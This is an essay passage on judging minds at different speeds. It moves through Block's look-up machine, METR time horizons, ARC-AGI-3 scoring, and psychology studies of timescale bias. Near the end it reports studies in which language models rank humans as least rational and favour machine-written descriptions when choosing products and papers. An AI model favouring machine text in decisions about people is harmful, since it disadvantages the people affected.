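In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block considered an amended definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies in a way that averts an exponential explosion of search. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the constant threat of this explosion. Dennett suggested using their idea against Block's look-up machine, which stores a reply to every possible conversation.

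Block answers that "averts" is ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough to get by, the look-up machine might count as intelligent, since it too could perhaps last through a reasonable test. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might count as unintelligent, because human thinking may well use methods that would explode on long enough problems and work only because people never face problems that long.

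The part of this dilemma about avoiding the explosion is convincing. A chess player who considers several replies to each move has to examine many more positions for every move she looks ahead. She manages by stopping after a few moves, and it would be absurd to call her unintelligent for that. A fast machine that searched the same way could look further ahead, but it would eventually have to stop too.

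The part about postponing the explosion is weaker. On Block's own estimate of 10^15 sensible choices for each sentence, a table for only six sentences would need 10^90 entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A factor of a million adds only 0.4 of a sentence. Block replies that a smaller vocabulary and some memory-saving tricks might put off the problem. He can also repeat his point that even an unbuildable machine is a counterexample, but this works only against an analysis of the concept of intelligence. Someone who wants a definition for the actual universe can say that people postpone the explosion for long enough and the look-up machine doesn't.

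Block gives another example that avoids this reply. He imagines a computer that predicts your behaviour by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It uses the same equations to simulate an hour or a year, so the work grows in proportion to the time simulated rather than exponentially. Block thinks the computer still isn't intelligent, because it is calculating the motions of particles and not thinking about what you said. But he admits that he has given little argument for this, and a functionalist would reject it. The example shows that some people would still deny that a system thinks even if its work grows this slowly.

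### Measuring machines in human hours

Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of intelligence, so many researchers who evaluate today's AI systems use human performance as the unit of measurement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the time people take to complete a task.

METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate how long a task takes people when the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. This length is the model's *50 per cent time horizon*.

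METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

In a horizon of 16 hours, the hours are how long the tasks take people, which is a measure of difficulty, and not how long the model works. If engineers made the model a million times faster, or too slow to be practical, and changed nothing else, it would succeed and fail on the same tasks and its horizon would stay at 16 hours.

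Fast machines could run a test like METR's but time one another instead of people. At k = 1,000,000, a job that takes a skilled person 16 hours would take a fast mind 58 milliseconds. They would therefore report the same model's horizon as 58 milliseconds, though both figures would describe the same ability.

But besides serving as a unit, human time determines which tasks count as hard. Machines that found multiplication easy and interpreting photographs hard would rank the tasks differently, and a model might then look better or worse than it does on METR's chart. Only fast minds that did the same mental work as people would rank the tasks as METR does.

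Measuring tasks in human hours makes sense for an employer who wants to know how much skilled human work a model could take over. But METR's measure doesn't depend on how long the model takes, so it is a poor guide to whether the model could do a job with strict deadlines, such as air traffic control. It also can't show whether models or people are intelligent.

### Counting moves against human players

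ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with people by the number of moves they take. It is a set of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and it applies his view that a test of intelligence needs a human frame of reference. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, because the designers wanted to test reasoning and not reflexes.

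The foundation considered counting time, computing power, data and risk, but decided to count only actions. A player therefore gets the same score whether it thinks for a microsecond or a month before each action, provided it takes the same actions.

The score on each level compares the player's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a program for playing such games, gives the official rule as (h/a)², with a maximum of 1.15. (The foundation's own paper puts the limit inside the square, which would allow 132 per cent and contradicts the maximum of 115 per cent in its text.) If the baseline is 40 actions, a player who uses 40 scores 100 per cent, one who uses 80 scores 25 per cent, and one who uses 400 scores 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, so a player who completes only the first two levels of a five-level game can score at most 20 per cent.

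The human baseline is stricter than it sounds because it excludes people who didn't complete the level. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the foundation ranks those who completed it by number of actions and uses the middle result, or the worse of the two middle results if the number is even. If only four of the ten finish, the baseline is the third-best result. The foundation's claim that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten testers solved each one, though often six or more did. Someone who finished every level but used twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25 per cent, which would not mean that she was a quarter as intelligent as someone who matched the baseline.

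The baseline has also changed. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that on 14 April 2026 the foundation replaced the second-best human with the median one, raised the limit on each level from 1 to 1.15, and issued new versions of fifteen games. Suppose the second-best player needed 30 actions on a level and the median player needed 45. A machine that used 60 would score 25 per cent under the old rule and 56 per cent under the new one. Scores from before and after that date are therefore not comparable.

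When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. In September, according to the foundation's post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the score to use when comparing models.

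The gap between those scores is a reason to be cautious about low ones. A model may fail because of how it receives or stores information, not because it reasons badly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) says in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had argued earlier that perception wasn't the obstacle. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on its own and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had built, although in another game it scored zero either way. The first result shows that the model could read the grid well enough when it had a suitable strategy, and that its score of zero didn't mean it was incapable of playing the game.

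Counting moves helps show how well someone learns a new situation from little experience, and it puts fast and slow players on the same scale. But speed still matters in practice, because a player with more time to think may need fewer moves. Suppose the woman who asked about the train plays for 20 minutes against a machine at k = 1,000,000. For each second she takes over a move, the machine can do 11.6 days of thinking. She will probably find out what a button does by pressing it, which counts as a move, while the machine can first work through everything it has already seen. If it finishes in half as many moves, that may be because it reasons better, or only because it did far more reasoning. To find out which, a tester could give her as many days per move as the machine had, if she were willing to play for that long.

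## How people and language models judge minds unlike their own

A tester who counts moves instead of seconds can keep speed out of the score. But most opinions about minds don't come from tests. People watch something move, or read something it wrote, and quickly judge how clever it is. Nobody can yet observe how a mind at k = 1,000,000 makes such judgments, but psychologists have measured how people make them, and researchers have begun to study how language models do.

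### As stupid as trees

Dennett (1996), in *Kinds of Minds*, suggests that people see a mind most readily in something that moves at about human speed. He asks the reader to imagine filming the quickest-witted person they know at 30,000 frames a second and showing the film at 30, which slows her down a thousand times. A remark that took her three seconds would last 50 minutes, and Dennett doubts that viewers could tell how clever she was. Speeding up a film has the opposite effect, so that in time-lapse a growing plant seems to race its neighbour for the sunlight and to duck and weave like a boxer. Dennett thinks that size has a similar effect, and that more people would credit gnats with minds if gnats were as big as seagulls.

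Dennett calls the preference for our own pace "timescale chauvinism". He imagines Martians who have the same sorts of thoughts as people, but thousands or millions of times faster. People would seem to them "about as stupid as trees", and they would be inclined to scoff at the idea that people have minds. Dennett says that they would be wrong, and he concludes that anyone who denies that a very slow mind could exist needs a better reason than a preference for the human rate of thought. He published this reversed argument about the beer cans long before the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy added its sentence about fast extraterrestrials.

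Dennett then looks for a better reason for the Martians' judgment. Like Suber, he considers a minimum speed for minds, but he finds no convincing explanation of why a mind would appear above that speed and not below it. He also keeps his 1987 view that a mind has to be fast enough for its surroundings, but people are fast enough for theirs, so this view doesn't support the Martians' judgment.

Dennett argues that the Martians would be wrong, but he gives less support for his prediction that they would scoff. He bases that prediction on how films of people and plants strike us. In 1996 the evidence for this was mostly common experience, but psychologists later tested whether pace affects how much mind people see in something.

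### Robots, walkers and a purple blob

*Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reports four studies. In the first, 240 people in three groups rated a total of 22 things, including animals, plants, humans and rocks. They marked one 115-millimetre line to show how fast each thing moves and another to show how much it appears to have a mind. Humans averaged 68 for movement and 108 for mind. The further a thing's speed was from the human speed, the less mind people tended to see in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups. Among the animals, those with middling speeds got the highest ratings for mind, and the weight of an animal's brain didn't predict its rating.

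This is suggestive, but sloths, houseflies and dogs differ in much more than speed. People may think little of a housefly's mind because it is an insect, and well of a dog's because they have lived with one. The researchers also chose which animals to include, and made sure that some were very slow and some very fast.

In the second study, Morewedge and colleagues made slow, medium and fast versions of nine short films of robots, moving shapes and toy figures. The medium versions roughly matched the rhythm of a person walking. The slow versions ran at 7 to 45 per cent of that speed, and the fast versions at 2.5 to 8 times that speed. Each of 63 students saw three films at each speed and rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent the figures seemed. Ratings were highest at the medium speed and lowest at the fast speed. However, the fast films lasted three seconds on average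 and the slow ones 88 seconds, so students had much less time to notice signs of a mind in the fast ones.

In the third study, forty-nine students watched films of someone walking down a busy city street, and rated how competent, intelligent and smart the walker seemed and how far he or she appeared to have a mind. The first walker each student saw went at 0.67, 1.35 (an ordinary walking speed) or 2.03 metres a second. Students rated the ordinary-speed walkers highest. This held when the researchers looked only at the first film each student saw, so the students weren't just comparing one walker with another.

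The last study is the most useful for the fast-mind problem. Ninety-four students watched a 35-second cartoon in which a purple blob oozes down a street and eats a stop sign, a car and a bicycle while people in the background jog, smoke or walk a dog. The blob moved at the same speed in every version, but the people moved at the blob's speed in one version, a third of that speed in another, and 3.3 times that speed in the last. Students credited the blob with the most mind when it moved at the same speed as the people.

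Students seem to have judged the blob against the people around it. If some fixed speed always suggested a mind, the blob would have got the same ratings in all three versions. The length of the film and how easy the blob was to follow can't explain the difference, because students had equally long to watch it and it ate the car equally fast each time. But the effect was small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in twenty.

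A fast machine with the same habit might attribute very different amounts of mind to the same person, depending on what surrounded her. The woman who asked about the train would seem almost motionless next to other fast machines. In a recording of a railway station, she would move at the same pace as everyone else, and the machine might find her as lively as the other passengers. If so, its opinion of people would depend partly on whether it usually saw them among machines or among other people.

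These studies also tested a very narrow range of speeds. The slowest film slowed its figure about fourteen times, and the slowest walkers went at about a third of the usual pace. By contrast, Dennett's witty woman is a thousand times slower than normal, and the woman on the telephone is a million times slower than the machine. At those speeds, a preference for ordinary walking over dawdling would not necessarily become a denial that someone has a mind at all.

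### Do people see more mind, or just like it more?

Perhaps people simply like someone who walks normally and then rate that person well on any desirable trait, including consciousness, intelligence and competence. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*. For example, people tend to credit good-looking strangers with better personalities.

In *Timescale Halo* (2014), Hernandez, Preston and Hepler tested this explanation using the original films of walkers and asking about bad traits as well as good ones. Preston had also worked on the 2007 studies. Scheming takes at least as much thought as being helpful, so people should find an ordinary walker more capable of scheming if they really see more mind in that walker, but less scheming if they merely like that walker more.

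In a pilot with 51 students, the ordinary walker scored lowest on bad traits and highest on good ones, averaging 4.89 out of 7 on good traits against 4.22 for the slow walker and 4.68 for the fast one. The pattern was the same in the main study, which had 96 students and a longer list of bad traits. Good traits averaged 4.59 for the ordinary walker, 4.24 for the slow one and 4.12 for the fast one, while bad traits averaged 3.92, 4.21 and 4.46 in the same order. Hernandez and colleagues also asked how positive each student felt towards each walker. These feelings statistically accounted for 22 per cent of the link between unusual speed and good traits, and 63 per cent of the link with bad ones.

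The results support the halo explanation for walkers, though 22 per cent leaves a lot unexplained. The ratings for single traits are also less consistent than the averages. In the table, the ratings for "conscious" come from the pilot and the rest from the main study.

| Trait | Slow walker | Ordinary walker | Fast walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 5.16 | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| Clever | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.53 |
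| Smart | 4.30 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Patient | 5.07 | 4.69 | 3.02 |
| Scheming | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.47 |
| Lonely | 5.31 | 4.00 | 4.27 |

Students rated the slow walker as less smart but no less clever, although the two words mean nearly the same thing. Some of the other ratings probably need no general theory, since a person who hurries looks impatient and one who dawdles alone along a busy street looks lonely. The trait most relevant to how fast minds might judge slow ones is "conscious", and speed made almost no difference to that rating.

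If fast machines have only a halo effect, they might find people strange or tiresome without thinking them mindless. They might even suspect people of scheming, which would mean crediting them with a fair amount of thought. However, nobody asked whether the purple blob seemed deceitful. Hernandez and colleagues studied only human walkers, and they say their explanation may not apply to robots and cartoons.

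### Attempts to find the effect again

In an undergraduate thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others*, Zhuzha (2011) tested whether pace matters when walkers move at everyday speeds. The 2007 study had used speeds at which hardly anyone walks, 2.4 kilometres an hour or less for the slow walkers and 7.3 or more for the fast ones. Zhuzha filmed walkers on an empty street at 3.92, 4.66 and 5.72 kilometres an hour. Her 64 participants gave them almost identical average mind ratings of 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7.

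With only about twenty people for each speed, she could easily have missed a modest effect. The empty street may also have mattered, because the blob study suggests that people judge pace by comparison with others they can see. Still, her result is evidence that small differences in pace don't much affect how people judge each other in daily life.

Zhuzha also tested whether people use their own pace as the standard. She secretly timed her participants as they walked down a corridor to drop a questionnaire into a box. Those who walked at about the same speed as the person in the film didn't see any more mind in that person than the others did. Participants did see more mind in people they liked or thought similar to themselves, which fits the halo explanation. When she asked them to imagine a typical fast walker and a typical slow one, they credited the fast one with slightly more mind, though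 the films had no such effect.

Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution ...*, showed people cartoons of two stick figures and scored the viewers' descriptions for how much purpose they mentioned. In some cartoons the figures drifted at random, in some they did something together, such as dancing or fighting, and in others one figure seemed to trick or coax the other. Playing the cartoons at 23 frames a second instead of 10 lowered the scores for the random movement and for the dancing and fighting, but not for the tricking and coaxing. So a higher speed made less difference when the behaviour itself strongly suggested a mind.

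That is encouraging for people who hope a fast machine will judge them well, because a sensible question about trains is much stronger evidence of a mind than a way of walking. But the researchers only sped the figures up, and by little more than a factor of two.

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people have this bias because reading something's mind is useful only when it helps them deal with it. Knowing what a very fast thing wants doesn't help if you can neither catch it nor get away from it, and you can outmanoeuvre a very slow thing without knowing what it wants. A machine at k = 1,000,000 could outmanoeuvre anybody, so on this account it would have little use for reading human minds.

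But usefulness depends on more than speed. Zhuzha describes an experiment in which Adam Waytz and colleagues paid some people for each correct prediction of what a robot would do next. Those people credited the robot with more human-like mental states than people who weren't paid this way. A machine that depended on people for its electricity could likewise credit them with mental states more like its own.

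### Slow motion can suggest more thought

Slowing a person down doesn't always make her seem less thoughtful. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, showed people surveillance footage of a murder and replays of violent contact in American football. In four experiments with 1,610 participants, they found that slow motion could make the same act look more deliberate, partly because viewers felt the attacker had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed. In four more experiments, with 2,737 participants, showing viewers the footage at both normal and slow speed reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

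Later studies of referees have had mixed results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that officials tended to choose more severe penalties after watching slow-motion clips. But Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, found no general increase in perceived intent in slow motion. They showed 60 incidents to 80 of the 100 professional officials who work in the top two English football divisions. The officials called the contact deliberate 54 per cent of the time at quarter speed and 56 per cent at normal speed, a difference that could easily be chance. Slow motion made incidents that had earned a yellow card look less serious and those that had earned a red card look more serious. Mather and Breivik also point out that the earlier sports experiment tested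 members of the public on a single tackle.

The slow-motion experiments don't contradict the studies of robots and walkers, because viewers of a murder film already assume that the murderer has a mind and are judging whether he meant to kill. A fast machine that already accepted that people think might therefore credit them with too much thought. When the woman pauses for one second before she answers, the machine has time for 11.6 days of thinking, and it might imagine that she spent those days choosing her words. A machine that knew her speed could correct for this, but the viewers who knew the real time had trouble doing so.

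### Plants as the slow party

Lovelock expected fast machines to regard us much as we regard plants, so it matters how well people judge things that live so slowly. A bean shoot takes about two hours to sweep round in a circle, too slowly for anyone to see, but in a film sped up a thousand times it seems to grope for something to climb.

In the first study by Morewedge and colleagues, people's average rating of mind on the 115-millimetre line was 32 for the Venus flytrap, 18 for a vine, 11 for a sunflower and 6 for a rock. The flytrap is the only one of the three plants that people can easily see moving. It also catches insects, which looks more purposeful than growing up a wall, so speed is probably not the whole explanation.

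Some botanists believe that people overlook the intelligence of plants because plants are slow. In a 2013 *New Yorker* article, the plant scientist Stefano Mancuso told the journalist Michael Pollan a science fiction story, which he later realised was a half-remembered episode of *Star Trek*. Aliens who live much faster than humans arrive on Earth, see no movement in us, decide that we are inert material, and exploit us. Mancuso compared the way the aliens treat humans to the way humans treat plants.

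The comparison depends on evidence that plants do something intelligent. In 2014 Monica Gagliano, Mancuso and two colleagues reported an experiment on mimosas, which fold their leaves when disturbed. They repeatedly dropped potted mimosas a short distance. After many harmless drops the plants stopped folding their leaves, and they still didn't fold them when dropped again about a month later. Gagliano and her colleagues took this as evidence of learning and memory. In 2016 she and others reported that pea seedlings had learned to use the breeze from a fan to predict where light would appear. But when Kasey Markel repeated the pea experiment in 2020 with more plants, he found no sign of such learning.

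Lincoln Taiz and seven other biologists argued in 2019 that plants neither have nor need consciousness, because they have nothing with the complex organisation of an animal's brain. This objection is about structure rather than speed, so they would presumably still deny that a plant was conscious if it did everything a million times faster.

Sceptics also object that speeding up a film of a plant adds an appearance of purpose that isn't in the plant. The objection is a good one, because people easily see purpose in moving things that have none. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around. Zhuzha recounts that one viewer described a man (the large triangle) waiting for a girl (the circle), who turns up with another man (the small triangle). Seeing a boxer in a time-lapse film of a bean plant is therefore very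 weak evidence that the plant acts with purpose.

But this objection doesn't show that slow things lack purposes. Slow motion hid the intelligence of Dennett's witty woman, and playing her film at normal speed would reveal it. Speeding up or slowing down a film can make something look purposeful, but that doesn't settle whether it is. Botanists can instead put a pole beside some shoots and not others, and use the camera to compare where the shoots go. Playback speed doesn't change how many reach the pole, though even a clear difference between the groups would show only that the shoots respond to the pole, not that they want it.

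Dennett asks whether plants might be "very slow animals" whose sentience people have missed. He accepts that plants respond sensibly to their surroundings. They grow leaves towards light and roots towards water, and some temporarily change the chemistry of their edible parts when animals start to eat them. But he points out that animals also have slow systems like these, such as the hormones that prepare some species for winter. These keep working when an animal is asleep or in a coma, and people don't usually call that sentience. "Sentience" has no settled definition, so this is partly a decision about how to use the word. Dennett judges plants by comparing them with equally slow systems in ourselves, not by their slowness alone.

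A fast machine could do the same with people by looking for a slow process of its own that resembled human thought. If it found one that worked without intelligence, such as a program that gradually adjusts its cooling fans, it might think human behaviour was no more than that. But people can also answer questions, which the fan program doesn't do. Dennett thinks conversation normally settles whether another person has a mind, because words can clear up doubts that gestures leave open. The woman can explain why she needs to stop in York, while botanists have no evidence of that kind about a bean.

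### Language models as judges of people

Language models are the only machines today whose opinions of people researchers can study in any detail. Researchers can do this with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is 33. If the others all work that out and choose 33, the best choice is 22, and if they all choose 22, it is about 15. Players who all reasoned perfectly, and knew that the others did, would choose 0. A good player's number therefore shows how far she expects the others to follow this reasoning.

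In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), Kyung-Hoon Kim gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in 4,200 trials. In each trial, he told the model that its opponents were humans, other AI models, or AI models like itself. Of the 28 models, 21, mostly the more advanced ones, chose clearly lower numbers against AI opponents than against humans. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves as the most rational, other AI models next and humans last.

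This may just be good play, though it resembles the contempt that Dennett expected from his Martians. When the Danish newspaper Politiken ran the game in 2005, more than 19,000 people played, and two-thirds of the average was about 21.6. A player who assumed that everyone reasoned perfectly and chose 0 would have lost. A model that chooses a higher number against people may therefore be predicting their play correctly, and it still has to treat them as reasoning to some extent.

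Other experiments show that models overestimate how rationally people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked models to predict how people choose between gambles. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone can take £45 for certain or toss a coin for either £100 or nothing. The toss is worth £50 on average, so a person who cared only about the average would take it, but many people prefer the certain £45. The models' predictions followed the rule of choosing the highest average more closely than people's real choices did. The study tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so newer ones may predict better.

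Kim's and Liu's results are compatible, because a model can rank people below machines and still overestimate how rational people are. A teacher can likewise rank a pupil last and still overestimate her mark. Neither result suggests that models judge people to be mindless.

In a third experiment, reported in *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues gave models pairs of descriptions of consumer products, academic papers and films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. The researchers worry that models which make decisions for companies could disadvantage people who don't get a model to write for them.

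This resembles an own-kind standard, because the models favoured text like their own. But they were choosing between products, papers and films, and nobody asked them how intelligent the writers were. They may simply have preferred the smooth style that models are trained to produce. Such a preference can put some people at a disadvantage without involving any judgment about their minds.

None of these three experiments varied speed, so they can't show whether a machine would look down on people for being slow. The models knew or could tell something about who their opponents or writers were, but not how long anyone had taken to think.

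Training also limits what language models show about machine minds in general. A language model learns from human writing, including insults, compliments and science fiction about contemptuous robots. That writing probably also includes published results from the two-thirds game, so a model may choose a higher number against people because it has learned what people usually choose. Companies then train models further on human ratings of their answers, and few raters would reward a model for calling them stupid. If a model says people are intelligent, it may only be repeating what people think of themselves, or what they like to hear.

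If engineers build future fast machines from language models, the opinions those machines pick up from people will partly shape how they judge us. This influence might not favour us, because English speakers call a clever person quick and a stupid one slow. A fast mind with a different history might judge people quite differently.

Researchers could test whether a language model judges slower people to be less intelligent by giving it copies of the same conversation with only the timestamps changed, so that the person seems to answer after a second, a day or a year. If the model rated the person as less intelligent when the delays were longer, it would have a timescale bias of its own. The researchers could then tell it that the person's messages had travelled by slow post, and see whether the rating rose.
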